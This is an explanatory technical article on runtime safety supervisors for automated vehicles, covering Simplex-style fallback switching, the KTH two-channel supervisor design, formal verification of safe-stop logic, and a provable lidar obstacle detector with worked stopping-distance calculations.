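# Runtime supervisors for automated vehicles

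## What a runtime supervisor does and why testing before release is not enough

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. A runtime supervisor is a component that monitors this system while the car is on the road. When the driving software can no longer be trusted, the supervisor either restricts what the software may do or takes over from it. Other names for it include safety monitor, checker, safety kernel and safety bag. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) places it within fault detection, isolation and recovery, a practice familiar from avionics.

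Automated vehicles need a runtime supervisor largely because they use machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can fully specify a network that learns from examples or validate it in every condition it will meet, and that the network can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Engineers add a supervisor because they assume some of these errors will still occur on the road.

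### One car in fog

A car is travelling on a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). Its nominal channel, the main, high-performance driving software, takes in camera, lidar, radar, satellite-positioning and map data. From these it builds a picture of the scene, predicts how other road users will move, and produces steering and speed commands. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this chain as typical.

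Suppose fog cuts the distance at which the forward camera can detect a stationary car from 150 metres to 60. With half a second of reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 12.5 metres before braking begins and another 62.5 metres before it stops. That total of 75 metres is longer than the camera's range in the fog. Yet the camera is working perfectly, so no fault code appears, and the nominal channel may well report an empty road because the camera cannot detect an obstacle 70 metres ahead.

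A supervisor could catch this by estimating visibility or by comparing the camera's detections with the radar's. Its mildest response is to cap the car's speed. A cap of 22 metres per second brings the stopping distance back to just under 60 metres. If the range then drops to 30 metres, the cap has to fall to 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and a car moving that slowly on a motorway is a hazard to traffic behind it. Such weather may also be outside the car's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

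At that point the supervisor transfers control from the nominal channel to the fallback, which can be a simpler behaviour, a second system or a human. Here the fallback might use the lane map and radar to steer onto the hard shoulder and stop. This stop is a minimal risk condition, a stable state that the vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue. Some risk remains, because another driver can still hit a car parked on a foggy shoulder.

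Salako and Muhammad call this arrangement doer, checker and fallback. In their version, a selector between the software and the wheels passes the nominal commands, rejects them, or switches to the fallback. Ferreira and colleagues say the checker should be simple because simplicity makes high reliability attainable. A supervisor as complex as the nominal channel would be about as hard to trust.

### Four sources of danger

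A car can become dangerous because a part breaks, such as when a camera develops dead pixels or a connector fails after years of vibration. This is called a random hardware fault. A design fault, such as a timing error that makes the code pair a fresh camera image with a stale radar reading, is present in every copy of the car from the day of release.

The fog is a performance limitation, a different class of problem in which the system fails to cope although nothing is broken. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. Cityscapes has no category for dogs, so the network cannot classify the dog correctly. Some danger also comes from other people, such as a driver who runs a red light and endangers an automated car that has no faults and perceives its surroundings perfectly.

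The international standard ISO 26262 covers broken parts and design faults. Engineers working under it rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how controllable it is, and the rating sets how rigorous the development must be. A newer international standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limitations and gaps in the specification, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) explains in its introduction that a second standard was necessary because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and looks for faults that make the car depart from it. A camera that performs inadequately in fog has no such fault, because it is working as designed.

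Both standards cover foreseeable misuse by other road users and the effects of surrounding traffic and weather. Some further standards also apply to matters such as electromagnetic interference. ISO 21448 does not cover cybersecurity threats.

Under ISO 21448, engineers also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) summarises the work as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. The unknown ones are the strongest reason for a supervisor, because testers cannot write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of.

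The sources can be hard to tell apart on the road. A failed lens heater and a bank of fog can produce much the same grey image, although the first is a degradation, a loss of capability in a part, and the second is a performance limitation. They need different remedies, because a backup camera can replace a broken one but fog blinds both. The fog example is a common-cause failure, in which one event or shared weakness disables both the nominal channel and its supervisor. Sources also combine, as when a worn camera that works in clear air fails in light mist, and the possible combinations soon become too many to list.

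### What a supervisor can watch

Some supervisors monitor the health of parts by checking temperatures, voltages, missing image frames and self-test results. A health check would find the failed lens heater, but it would pass the camera in the fog because the camera is working properly.

Others look for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data on which engineers trained and tested a component. In a method described by Cheng and colleagues, engineers run the training data through the network and store the pattern of artificial neurons that switch on for each example. On the road, the monitor rejects any decision whose pattern is not in the store. Fog might trigger such a monitor if the training images were mostly sunny. But Ferreira and colleagues stress that some OOD inputs are harmless and some familiar ones unsafe, so they would rather judge a monitor by how well it catches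 wrong predictions. For example, fog is a familiar input for a network trained on thousands of foggy images, but it can still hide a stationary car.

The remaining option is to monitor the safety of outputs by checking what the car is about to do. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites two current forms. One is a safety envelope such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about speeds and distances that a planned motion must satisfy. The other checks the planned path against the predicted movements of nearby road users and hands control to a fallback controller if they conflict.

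Output checks have the advantage of addressing the harm directly, whatever caused it, but they need to know where objects are. For a slow factory robot, it is enough to measure the distance to the nearest object with a laser and compare it with the braking distance. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a road car cannot stop for every object a laser registers, and that telling a pedestrian from a vehicle takes the kind of learned perception the supervisor was supposed to check. If an output check takes its list of obstacles from the nominal channel, it will miss any obstacle that the nominal channel misses in fog.

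*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection for landing aircraft, classifies monitors differently, by whether they check for unsuitable operating conditions, out-of-distribution inputs, or anomalous behaviour in the model's internal states or outputs. The first kind would suit the fog best, because a visibility measurement is enough to detect it without examining any neural network.

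### Misses and false alarms

Coverage and false alarms measure how well a supervisor works. Coverage is the share of the nominal channel's dangerous failures that the supervisor catches in time. A false alarm is an intervention when the nominal channel was behaving safely. False alarms matter for safety too, since needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end crash. A more sensitive trigger usually raises both coverage and false alarms.

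Salako and Muhammad illustrate the two errors with an invented log. In one entry, the car is travelling at 14.5 metres per second with an object 20.9 metres ahead and the gap closing at 7.3 metres per second, so contact is less than three seconds away. The supervisor allows the nominal plan when it should have intervened. Two entries earlier, in nearly the same situation, it intervened unnecessarily. The false alarm is harder to establish because, once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Analysts must reconstruct that from recorded data, and their conclusion depends on the model they use.

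Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a supervisor because it can hide missed interventions. Salako and Muhammad suppose 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms, which is 99.992% correct. If only ten of those decisions called for an intervention, the supervisor made eight of them, a coverage of 80%. They also show that an assessor who lumps the two types of error together can become badly overconfident. In one of their worked cases, an assessor who separates them needs about a thousand times more error-free decisions to regain 95% confidence after a single failure, and in another, no number of error-free decisions is enough.

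### The arithmetic of road testing

Testing before release cannot cover every scenario, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as an extension of testing into operation. A developer might still hope to show that a car is safe by driving it for long enough.

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester must drive without a failure for long enough that a car with rate λ would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. Showing that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours without a failure, which is about 3,400 years for a single car driving day and night.

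*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the best-known version of this calculation. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles in the best case, in which nobody died. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, running around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they are much easier to test. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a few million miles could be enough for either, if none occurred over that distance.

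Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars, and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Events have supported the objection about fleet size. Waymo, the American robotaxi operator, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the pace it had reported earlier, more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million within days. Those miles were not free of failures in Kalra and Paddock's sense. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse, regardless of fault, where human drivers would have had nearly sixty. This is strong evidence that the service has been safer than the average human driver in the cities where it runs.

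Waymo's miles are weaker evidence about its next software release, because they accumulated in public service while the company kept approving new releases, and the 3/λ rule assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, the safety researcher whom Jones was answering, defended the RAND calculation as a check on what one could claim in the best possible conditions, but agreed that this assumption is normally wrong.

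### What a new version does to the old miles

*Certified Control* (2021) holds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered before it. This concern is reasonable, because retraining a network to handle roadworks better can make it worse at something else, and miles driven before the update can't reveal that. But discarding all those miles after every update seems too severe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out the middle ground between keeping all the earlier evidence and discarding it.

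They start with an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that version A is a hundred times safer than a human driver. To become 95% confident of the much weaker claim that A is at least as safe as a human, the assessor needs only 69 million miles without a death, because the odds need to rise only from 9:1 to 19:1. The developer then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's miles count in full and B needs none of its own. At 99% certainty, B needs about 19 million more miles. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

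That last result, which looks absurd, arises because there were strong independent grounds for confidence in version A from the start, while confidence in B rests only on its resemblance to A. With a one-in-five doubt about that resemblance, A could well be excellent and B poor, and driving more miles in A cannot rule this out.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar ratio between old and new evidence for a milder change, moving the same car from winter into summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves changes to the software itself for future work.

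Mileage can therefore be only one part of the evidence for a release. Developers combine it with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo bases its claim that a configuration is safe enough on its safety framework and safety case before release, then uses the crash record to check them. In calculations by Zhao and colleagues, justified confidence before the driving starts reduces the required miles the most. They suggest that one source of this confidence could be a simple, separately verified safety subsystem. The claim that a good supervisor can shorten the assurance of each new release rests on the same idea.

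## The KTH safety supervisor, a second channel that takes over

Engineers used small, trusted programs to guard large, untrusted ones well before robotaxis existed. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described a way to install new control software in a plant without stopping it, and demonstrated the method on a machine used to make semiconductors.

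Simplex has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a switch. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine. The switch gives control to the simpler one before the machine reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

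### Why the second controller is simple

Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise the 2001 paper of that title by Lui Sha, one of Seto's co-authors. Sha argues that complexity causes bugs and that removing them takes effort, which is always limited. In his model, a program of complexity C built with effort E runs for a fixed period without failing with probability e^(−C/E).

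Suppose C is 1 and E is 10, which gives a reliability of 90%. If three teams split the same effort and their programs vote, each program has a reliability of 74% and the majority is right 83% of the time, which is worse than the single program. The 83% assumes that the programs fail independently, but *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant computers remain vulnerable to shared design faults. A controller one tenth as complex, built with a third of the effort, reaches 97% in the same model.

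The simple controller can protect the machine only if the system can tell when the complex one has gone wrong. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* starts with the easy case of sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, a quick check tests whether the result is in order, and a slow, verified program sorts it again if it isn't. Nobody can check a steering command for correctness in this way, so the switch instead checks whether the command would take the machine outside the region in which the simple controller still works. It rejects any command that might and lets the rest through.

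Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The new software was supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the old control laws could handle.

### When a takeover comes too late

In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues define the switching rule precisely. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over from it and keep the machine safe indefinitely. The system must switch to the simple controller whenever the complex one could take the machine out of the recoverable states before the next check.

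For example, a car may be approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with no room to swerve. The fallback takes half a second to act and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, while braking, so it needs about 43 metres to stop.

At 40 metres the lorry is still two seconds away, but the state is no longer recoverable. Even with maximum braking, the fallback would hit the lorry at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h). Foo similarly argues in the slides that the limit of safety can't serve as the trigger, because a car that has almost reached a wall has no room left to stop.

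The time between checks adds a little more distance. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, and a faulty nominal channel could accelerate the car during that time. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the last safe point to switch moves out to about 46 metres.

A wet road changes the distance needed much more. If braking falls to 4 metres per second squared, an illustrative figure, the car needs 60 metres, and at 3 it needs 77. A switch set for a dry road would act at 43 metres, so on the wet road the car would hit the lorry at 11.5 metres per second (42 km/h).

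If the supervisor always assumed a wet road, it would take over at 60 metres even on dry days, while the nominal channel still had 17 metres in which to start braking by itself. Many of those takeovers would be false alarms. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the same limit for Simplex in general, where the safe controller's certified region limits how freely the complex controller can act. They construct the region at runtime to suit the current context.

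Musau and colleagues measured this drawback on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their switch computes every position the car could reach in the next second and hands over control if any of them overlaps an obstacle. With exact values for the car's dynamics, a neural network that steered from camera images stayed in control 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty in those values, that fell to 45%. When the car also had to estimate its own position, 45% uncertainty left the network in control less than 2% of the time, so there was little point in having it, even though the switch was working as designed.

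Their collision results were mixed. In simulated races with obstacles, a simple path-following controller crashed in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up, but never crashed with Simplex guarding it. Even with Simplex, the neural network crashed in four out of five runs in its worst set-up. A third controller, which steers for the widest gap, had no collisions in one slow set-up without Simplex but crashed in every run with it. The researchers had not verified their safety controller, so this was not a test of Simplex with a proven fallback. They later eliminated the collisions by looking further ahead, but this caused many more takeovers.

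### Two channels in one car

At KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues extended Simplex to automated cars in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018). A classic Simplex design requires engineers to work out in advance every state from which the safe controller can recover. They can't do this for public roads, so the KTH design also estimates risk while the car drives. It covers hardware failures too, which Yang and colleagues say Simplex is not meant to tolerate.

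The KTH team considered duplicating the nominal channel. Two copies would keep the car running more often, but engineers would still have to show that the complex software was safe, and a shared weakness could make both fail. If the two channels used different software, somebody would have to decide which was right when they disagreed. The same problem arises at Mobileye and NVIDIA, where one driving system checks another. The team chose a supervisor that is simpler than the nominal channel and uses different methods, preferably predictable ones based on explicit models.

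The nominal channel does all the ordinary driving and keeps its own running estimate of risk. The supervisor runs two loops. One checks the nominal channel and operates the switch. The other continuously plans a safe manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop or a move to the roadside, so that one is ready when the switch changes over. The supervisor needs this limited driving ability because simply stopping can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

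The supervisor also has its own sensors, independent of the nominal channel's. They need to be highly reliable but only have to support a short manoeuvre. Törngren and colleagues suggest that they could be developed from the sensors in today's active safety systems.

The nominal channel sends the supervisor its sensor status, its self-diagnosis results, a list of nearby objects with their expected intentions, and its plan for the next few moments, including any safety manoeuvre. The supervisor also has its own sensors, so it may detect a lorry that is missing from the list.

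Both channels share a platform made up of the steering, brakes, power supply and other basic parts of the car. The platform reports its condition to both channels. Each channel computes commands for it, and the switch determines which commands get through. Törngren and colleagues assume that manufacturers can make most of the platform fault-tolerant, but accept that this isn't possible for faults such as a flat tyre.

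The supervisor can fail too. In one version of the design, it sends the nominal channel a "live signal", a regular sign that it is still working. If the signal stops, the nominal channel has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. This may be cheaper than installing a second supervisor, but the car has no backup during that manoeuvre.

Törngren and colleagues then assign each source of danger to a channel:

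| Source of danger | Nominal channel | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and outside events | Detects and handles | No role |
| Faults in the platform | Detects and handles | No role |
| Hardware or design faults in the nominal channel | Checks itself | Detects through safety constraints |
| Hardware or design faults in the supervisor | Notices that the live signal has stopped | Checks itself |
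| Common-cause failures | No role | No role |
| Performance limitations of the nominal channel | Unresolved | Unresolved, perhaps through safety constraints |
| Performance limitations of the supervisor | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Neither channel can detect a common-cause failure at runtime, so engineers have to prevent it in the design. That depends heavily on how separate the channels are. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run a neural network and its safety functions in isolated compartments on a single chip. The isolation protects the safety functions from cyberattacks and erratic timing on the network's side, but a failure of the chip would disable both.

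The unresolved rows are the most serious gap in the design, because they include the foggy camera and the unseen pedestrian. Simpler, more defensive perception in the supervisor might catch some of the objects that the nominal channel misses, but it might also brake for objects that aren't there. Törngren and colleagues therefore assume that it is hard or impossible for the supervisor to overcome all of the nominal channel's performance limitations. Perception Simplex is a later attempt to solve part of this problem by checking a learned obstacle detector with a provable one.

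They also explain why the usual hazard analysis is poorly suited to performance limitations. ISO 26262 assumes that faults, such as a broken connector, occur independently of the traffic situation and so are unlikely to coincide with a dangerous moment. But a performance limitation appears only in particular situations, which are often dangerous. For example, a detector that misses pedestrians in dark clothing fails when such a pedestrian is in the road.

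### Internal and external constraints

The supervisor takes over when the car violates a safety constraint. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel and the platform. If the nominal channel reports its own critical error, the supervisor takes over directly. The supervisor also checks behaviour, for instance by comparing the path the nominal channel planned with the path the car is following. A car that planned to stay in its lane but is drifting out of it has an error, even if no component has reported one.

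External constraints concern the situation on the road. Engineers derive some of them in advance from a hazard analysis, such as not driving too close to the car in front and not changing lanes into the path of an approaching vehicle. For hazards that the analysis missed, the supervisor estimates risk as it drives. Törngren and colleagues write the set of acceptable driving scenarios as

ESC = { d : R̂(m, Δt) < R_max }

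Here d is a driving scenario and m is what the sensors report about it. R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds, combining the likelihood and severity of harm. R_max is the highest risk the designers accept.

Δt must be long enough for the car to stop after the alarm. Suppose the estimate extends the car's present motion. At 20 metres per second, the car would reach a lorry 43 metres ahead in 2.2 seconds, so Δt must be at least that long for the alarm to come in time on a dry road. On the wet road, where the stopping distance is 60 metres, Δt must be at least 3 seconds. If Δt were one second, the alarm would come at 20 metres and the car would hit the lorry at about 17 metres per second even on a dry road. A longer Δt gives more warning but also requires predicting what other drivers will do, and wrong predictions cause false alarms.

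The internal and external constraints catch different failures. If a camera image freezes on an empty road, the external risk is still low, so only an internal check can catch the problem early. If the nominal channel fails to detect the lorry, it may report no errors and follow its planned path perfectly, so that every internal check passes. Only the external risk estimate can then reveal the danger, provided that the supervisor's own sensors detect the lorry.

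An external violation can occur even when the nominal channel hasn't failed, for example because another driver cut in. The nominal channel is meant to respond with its own safety manoeuvre. The supervisor takes over if that manoeuvre doesn't happen or if the car violates an internal constraint during it. If no outside event explains the violation, the supervisor treats it as evidence of an undetected error and takes over.

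The drawback of this division of labour is that the car keeps moving while the supervisor waits for the nominal channel to respond. If the supervisor waits half a second at 20 metres per second, the car travels another 10 metres, so the threshold rises from 43 metres to 53. But a supervisor that doesn't wait will sometimes interrupt a nominal channel that was about to brake.

Törngren and colleagues stress that it is difficult to derive constraints that cover all relevant hazards. They expect this to be easier in a tightly controlled ODD, where many traffic hazards are rare or absent. They describe the paper as a position paper and problem formulation. They had not yet built the design, and they left the question of how many errors the two kinds of constraint would catch together to further work.

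### Proving the safe-stop logic

Krook, Svensson and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor*, took on the smaller problem of deciding when a car should abandon its trip and stop. They built the logic for this decision and proved properties of it. Their car, KTH's electric Research Concept Vehicle, had to drive by road from one car park to another. Their supervisor is a central coordinator that relies on the car's ordinary software, so it lacks the independent sensors of the 2018 design.

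On a normal trip, the supervisor requests paths through the first car park, along the road and through the second car park, then joins them. If the satellite positioning fails or a planner can't find a path, the supervisor activates a safe-stop planner, which holds a library of stopping manoeuvres computed in advance. This planner selects the manoeuvres that suit the car's current speed and discards any that would cause a collision. It then picks the best of the rest based on where and when the car would stop, preferring places outside the traffic lanes. If the safe-stop planner fails, the supervisor orders an emergency stop.

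The team checked this logic with the model checker SPIN, which explores every state that a model can reach and either confirms that a property always holds or produces a sequence of steps that violates it. They drew the supervisor as a finite-state machine, a diagram of modes and the conditions for moving between them, and used software to generate the car's code from it. They then translated the machine by hand into SPIN's language and added simplified models of the other components. The full model consisted of a car that moved along a line and six components that exchanged messages.

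SPIN proved seven properties:

- The software never gets stuck anywhere except in an intended end state.
- The car always comes to rest eventually.
- If the car reaches its goal, the supervisor has received all the necessary paths.
- The car never passes the end of one path without having the next, and never overshoots its goal.
- A safe stop happens only if there was a failure and the safe-stop planner succeeded.
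- An emergency stop happens only if there was a failure and the safe-stop planner failed as well.
- Every sensor failure leads to a safe stop or an emergency stop.

In the logic that SPIN uses, the last of these reads □(SensorFailure → ◇(SafeStop ∨ EmergencyStop)), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

The seven proofs took 247 seconds in total, and the hardest required a search through 127 million transitions. Krook and colleagues report no errors in the supervisor. SPIN's only counterexample, found in 0.6 seconds, was to a claim they wanted to see refuted, that the car can never reach its goal. The check is useful because a model in which the car never moves would satisfy several of the safety properties for the wrong reason. The team then simulated a positioning failure on a computer and in the real car, and each time the car stopped beside the road.

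These are strong results about the switching logic, but they leave out much of what makes a stop safe. The property that the car always eventually stops sets no deadline, and the model does not include a lorry, so a car that hit one before stopping would still satisfy the property. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) similarly criticises existing backup controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

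The proofs also assume that the other components behave as the model describes. The positioning software must detect its own failures, the trajectory planner must be able to stop the car at the end of a path, and the emergency brake must always work. Krook and colleagues say that these components are typically harder to verify formally, and they leave detecting hazardous states and handling actuator failures to future research. They also warn that writing the model by hand is error-prone. Even if everything works as assumed, the safe-stop planner may find no suitable manoeuvre, and the emergency brake will then probably stop the car in a traffic lane.

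Later projects have the same limitation. *Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a formally verified safety function for robots, but its proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators. For fault detection, researchers mostly have test results rather than proofs. In *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a vehicle's supervisor identified the correct event in an average of 94% of tests with injected faults. A proof that the car stops after every detected fault does not cover the other 6%.

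Krook (2022), in *Formal Methods and Safety for Automated Vehicles*, concludes that formal proofs are a viable way to support a safety case for the software that makes a car's tactical decisions. But Krook found it hard to anticipate how several requirements would interact, and the safety argument also imposes formal requirements on the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings.

### Commands that are safe now and fail later

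A command can pass every collision check and still leave the car with no good way to continue. For example, a car low on charge might drive safely past the last exit with a charging station. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor for such cases. It accounts for the checkpoints the car must visit, the areas it must avoid, and the car's goal and remaining fuel.

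Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if the car stays safe at every step and can still complete its mission. Otherwise a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. This check resembles the test for a recoverable state in Simplex, except that the car must remain able to complete its mission as well as avoid a crash.

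Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a motorway simulator, using faulty commands that would make the car skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste fuel. They used the same 108 runs for each method. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions, and a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety did not improve that figure. With the new monitor, the car completed 73% of its missions, and the share of runs in which it entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. The faults affected only the commands, so the experiment doesn't show how the monitor would perform if its own information about the road or the mission were wrong.

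Much of the gain came from looking ahead. A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the car's current state detected faults in 41% of runs, but its success rate stayed at 44% because it usually acted too late. The new monitor succeeded in 52% of runs when it looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead, with almost no further gain at eight steps.

Tsai and Hariri also measured false rejections in runs without faults. The monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six and 2% at eight. This erratic pattern is hard to interpret. It may come from very few runs, since the mission success rates in the same test are all multiples of one sixth.

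They also analysed 30 runs in which the monitor failed to save the mission. The fallback had activated in all 30, and 24 involved a failure of basic driving safety, often in dense traffic. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so in most of the failed runs the alarm came in time but the fallback could not get the car out of danger.

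## Perception Simplex, which checks a learned obstacle detector with a provable one

A Simplex switch can only protect the car from obstacles that appear in its input. If it takes obstacle positions from a nominal channel that has missed a stationary lorry, it will not start the fallback.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes involving automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the perception software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

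Perception Simplex adds a supervisor with its own obstacle detector, which is simple enough for engineers to prove what it will detect. Nobody can yet prove this for the large networks that drive cars. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026) still describes complete verification of realistic learned systems as out of reach and recommends Simplex-style supervision as a complement.

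### A detector with a proof

The provable detector is Depth Clustering, an algorithm that Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss had already developed for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions under which the algorithm is certain to find an obstacle.

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a slightly different angle. At every step of the rotation, the stack returns one column of points. The algorithm starts with the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and works upwards, computing the slope from each point to the next. Two points on a flat road give a slope of 0 degrees, and two points on the back of a lorry give 90. When the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

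The proof is short for an upright obstacle on flat ground that at least two beams hit. The road has a slope of 0 degrees, the line from the last road point to the first hit has some unknown slope, and the line between the first two hits has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore rises from 0 to 90 degrees in two steps, so at least one step must be 45 degrees or more. That is far above the threshold, so the algorithm can't miss the obstacle.

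If only one beam hits the obstacle, whether the algorithm detects it depends on the geometry. For example, a roof-mounted lidar with beams 0.4 degrees apart (an illustrative figure) might hit a low obstacle 40 metres away only once, 20 centimetres above the road, with the last road point 1.4 metres nearer. The line between the two points then rises at about 8 degrees, and the algorithm treats the obstacle as road.

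Because the beams fan out, an obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them from further away. With the same illustrative lidar, anything taller than about 56 centimetres is certain to catch two beams at 40 metres, and at 20 metres 28 centimetres is enough. Bansal and colleagues summarise the exact condition with a straight line that errs on the safe side. An obstacle of height y at distance x is certain to be found if

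y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. They extend the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, changes in the slope of the road and small errors in the measured distances. It covers only the step that separates road from obstacle. The full algorithm has later steps that reduce false detections, and a filter of that kind could in principle discard a real obstacle too.

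The provable detector doesn't identify the obstacles it finds. Bansal and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because avoiding a collision only requires knowing which parts of the road are clear. The detector does have to measure distance accurately. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes the ride worse, but overestimating it can cause a crash, so they tolerate an overestimate of at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance.

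The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes, picked at random from a public set of Waymo's sensor recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main lidar. An automatic check found 7,402 of them adequately detected and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected those by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases, they judged the label to be larger than the real object or out of position. The other 10 were one vehicle in consecutive frames, which the algorithm had detected but split into two boxes.

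This is a good result, but the sample is smaller than it looks because the same car can appear in hundreds of successive frames. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves. The test counted only misses, which a detector could avoid by marking everything as an obstacle.

### From an obstacle's height to a safe speed

For the lidar in their simulator, Bansal and colleagues use the condition y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034, with x and y in metres. They take the back of a saloon car to be 0.75 metres high, so the detector always finds the car within (0.75 + 0.034)/0.037, or 21.2 metres. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 metres leaves D = 21.1 metres in which to stop.

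A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction delay L and deceleration a, needs vL + v²/(2a) to stop. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD)

With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the formula gives 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. The other rows below come from changing one number at a time.

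| Change to the example | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Delay of 0.048 seconds | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 13.0 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Obstacle 0.3 metres high | 11.5 m/s (41 km/h) |
| Lidar that guarantees detection at 75 metres | 33.4 m/s (120 km/h) |

The 0.048-second delay is the sum of the worst times Bansal and colleagues measured for the detector and the override logic. It is nearly five times the delay they assumed but hardly changes the result, which depends much more on the obstacle's height. The car would have to slow to 41 km/h to be sure of stopping for an object 0.3 metres high, roughly the height of a person lying in the road.

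A better lidar helps the most. With the geometry of the 64-laser unit in Waymo's recordings, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres. At that range the guarantee would cover a saloon car at motorway speed on a dry road.

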